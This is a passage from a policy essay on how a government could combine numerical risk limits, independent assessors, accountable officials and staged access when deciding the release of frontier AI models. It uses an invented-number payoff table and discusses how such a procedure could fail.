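
### A combined procedure

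A government could use each style for the part of the decision it suits best. Officials would set public standards in advance, independent experts would assess the model, an accountable official would decide, and the company would widen access in stages. Citizens would periodically discuss how much risk is tolerable.

Setting the standards would be difficult. Ziosi and colleagues contrast AI with industries that have numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are easier to test, but they do not measure the likelihood of harm, which also depends on who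 wants to cause it and how well potential victims can protect themselves.

A public authority could combine the two approaches. It would state the highest probability it tolerates for a defined harm, then list the test results it would treat as exceeding this limit until better evidence is available. It should add a safety margin for tests that underestimate a model. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often fail to do this. The limit would be partly arbitrary at first, but it would give citizens something specific to criticise, unlike a company's promise to reduce risk sufficiently.

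The assessors would need to be independent of the developer. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external reviews in which the developer chose and paid the reviewer, defined the task and may have been able to block publication of unfavourable results. They discuss remedies including public or pooled funding, having regulators assign assessors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. The assessors should report the range of expert estimates and explain why they differ, so that the official can see whether the choice of weight matters.

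The official would then have to decide by a deadline and publish the reasons. The deadlock over maize 1507 shows why the law should also specify what happens if the official does nothing. A sensible default would allow restricted access if the assessors have found no breach of the standards, but publishing the weights would always require explicit approval. The company could still stop a release at any time.

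Staged access can reduce both the danger and the disagreement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that limiting the model to vetted customers cuts the benefit from 20 units to 12 but makes the catastrophe ten times less likely.

| Probability under full release | Loss counted once: full release / restricted access | Loss counted ten times: full release / restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | +19 / +11.9 | +10 / +11 |
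| 0.001 | +10 / +11 | −80 / +2 |
| 0.01 | −80 / +2 | −980 / −88 |

Restricted access is the best choice in four of the six cases. At the middle probability, the two groups disagreed about full release, but both prefer restricted access, so they can agree on what to do without agreeing on how heavily to weight the loss. This result depends on how well the restriction works. If it only halved the probability of the loss, the middle row for restricted access would be +7 and −38, and people who count the loss ten times would oppose restricted access too.

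Citizens could say in earlier panels which harms mattered most to them. They could discuss the weight and the limit every year or two, with a special session if a new kind of danger appeared. Parliament would then set the limit, so the official would apply a public judgement instead of inventing one for each release.

### How the combined procedure could fail

New capabilities can make a standard obsolete. A test of how well a model answers questions may miss the dangers of a model that works alone for several days. A government that had relied on the 2025 laboratory trial might still have felt reassured in late 2026, when newer models no longer made some of the mistakes that had held novices back. Xavier recommends reviewing the rules every three or six months and setting triggers that automatically tighten controls when certain capabilities or incidents appear. This would help, but a trigger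 works only for a danger that someone foresaw. Frequent reviews also make the rules less predictable and give companies more opportunities to lobby for weaker rules shortly before a launch.

Standards can also weaken without any change to their text if assessors consider only the marginal risk of each release. Ziosi and colleagues compare the unnoticed growth in total risk to slowly boiling a frog. An absolute limit would in principle prevent this growth, but assessors currently cannot reliably estimate the total risk from all the models in use, which they would need to do to apply the limit.

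The trial of the procedure cost $1.9 million, which is little for a large AI company, and its organiser considers finding skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. Few organisations can rigorously test a frontier model, so the same specialists may end up advising the government, working for developers and judging their products. Rotating the assessors does little good if there are only three or four to choose from.

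Staged access can create false confidence. A trouble-free month with vetted customers is little evidence of what criminals would do, because the company has kept them out. It does provide evidence about accidental failures if somebody looks for them, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, monitoring after release is still largely voluntary and inconsistent. The official should therefore require different evidence for each wider stage, such as attempts by independent testers to get around the safeguards, rather than wait for something to go wrong.

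The official's incentives may also distort the decision. The public would blame an official who approved a model that caused a disaster, but would rarely notice the medical research or software repairs lost through an unnecessary refusal. At a probability of 0.0001, refusal would leave both groups in the example worse off. Competition between countries creates the opposite pressure, since a government may approve a model for fear that a foreign company will release a similar one first.

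If a foreign company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, restrictions at home will achieve much less. Governments could reduce this danger by telling one another in advance which test results would make them restrict a model and what they would do next. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed much less to preventing a disaster when they did not know where the threshold lay, partly because they could not count on others to contribute. Sharing plans would reduce uncertainty about what others will do. But Mengesha expects companies to resist such disclosure because vague commitments leave them more room to bargain, and governments in a technological race have the same reason to stay vague.
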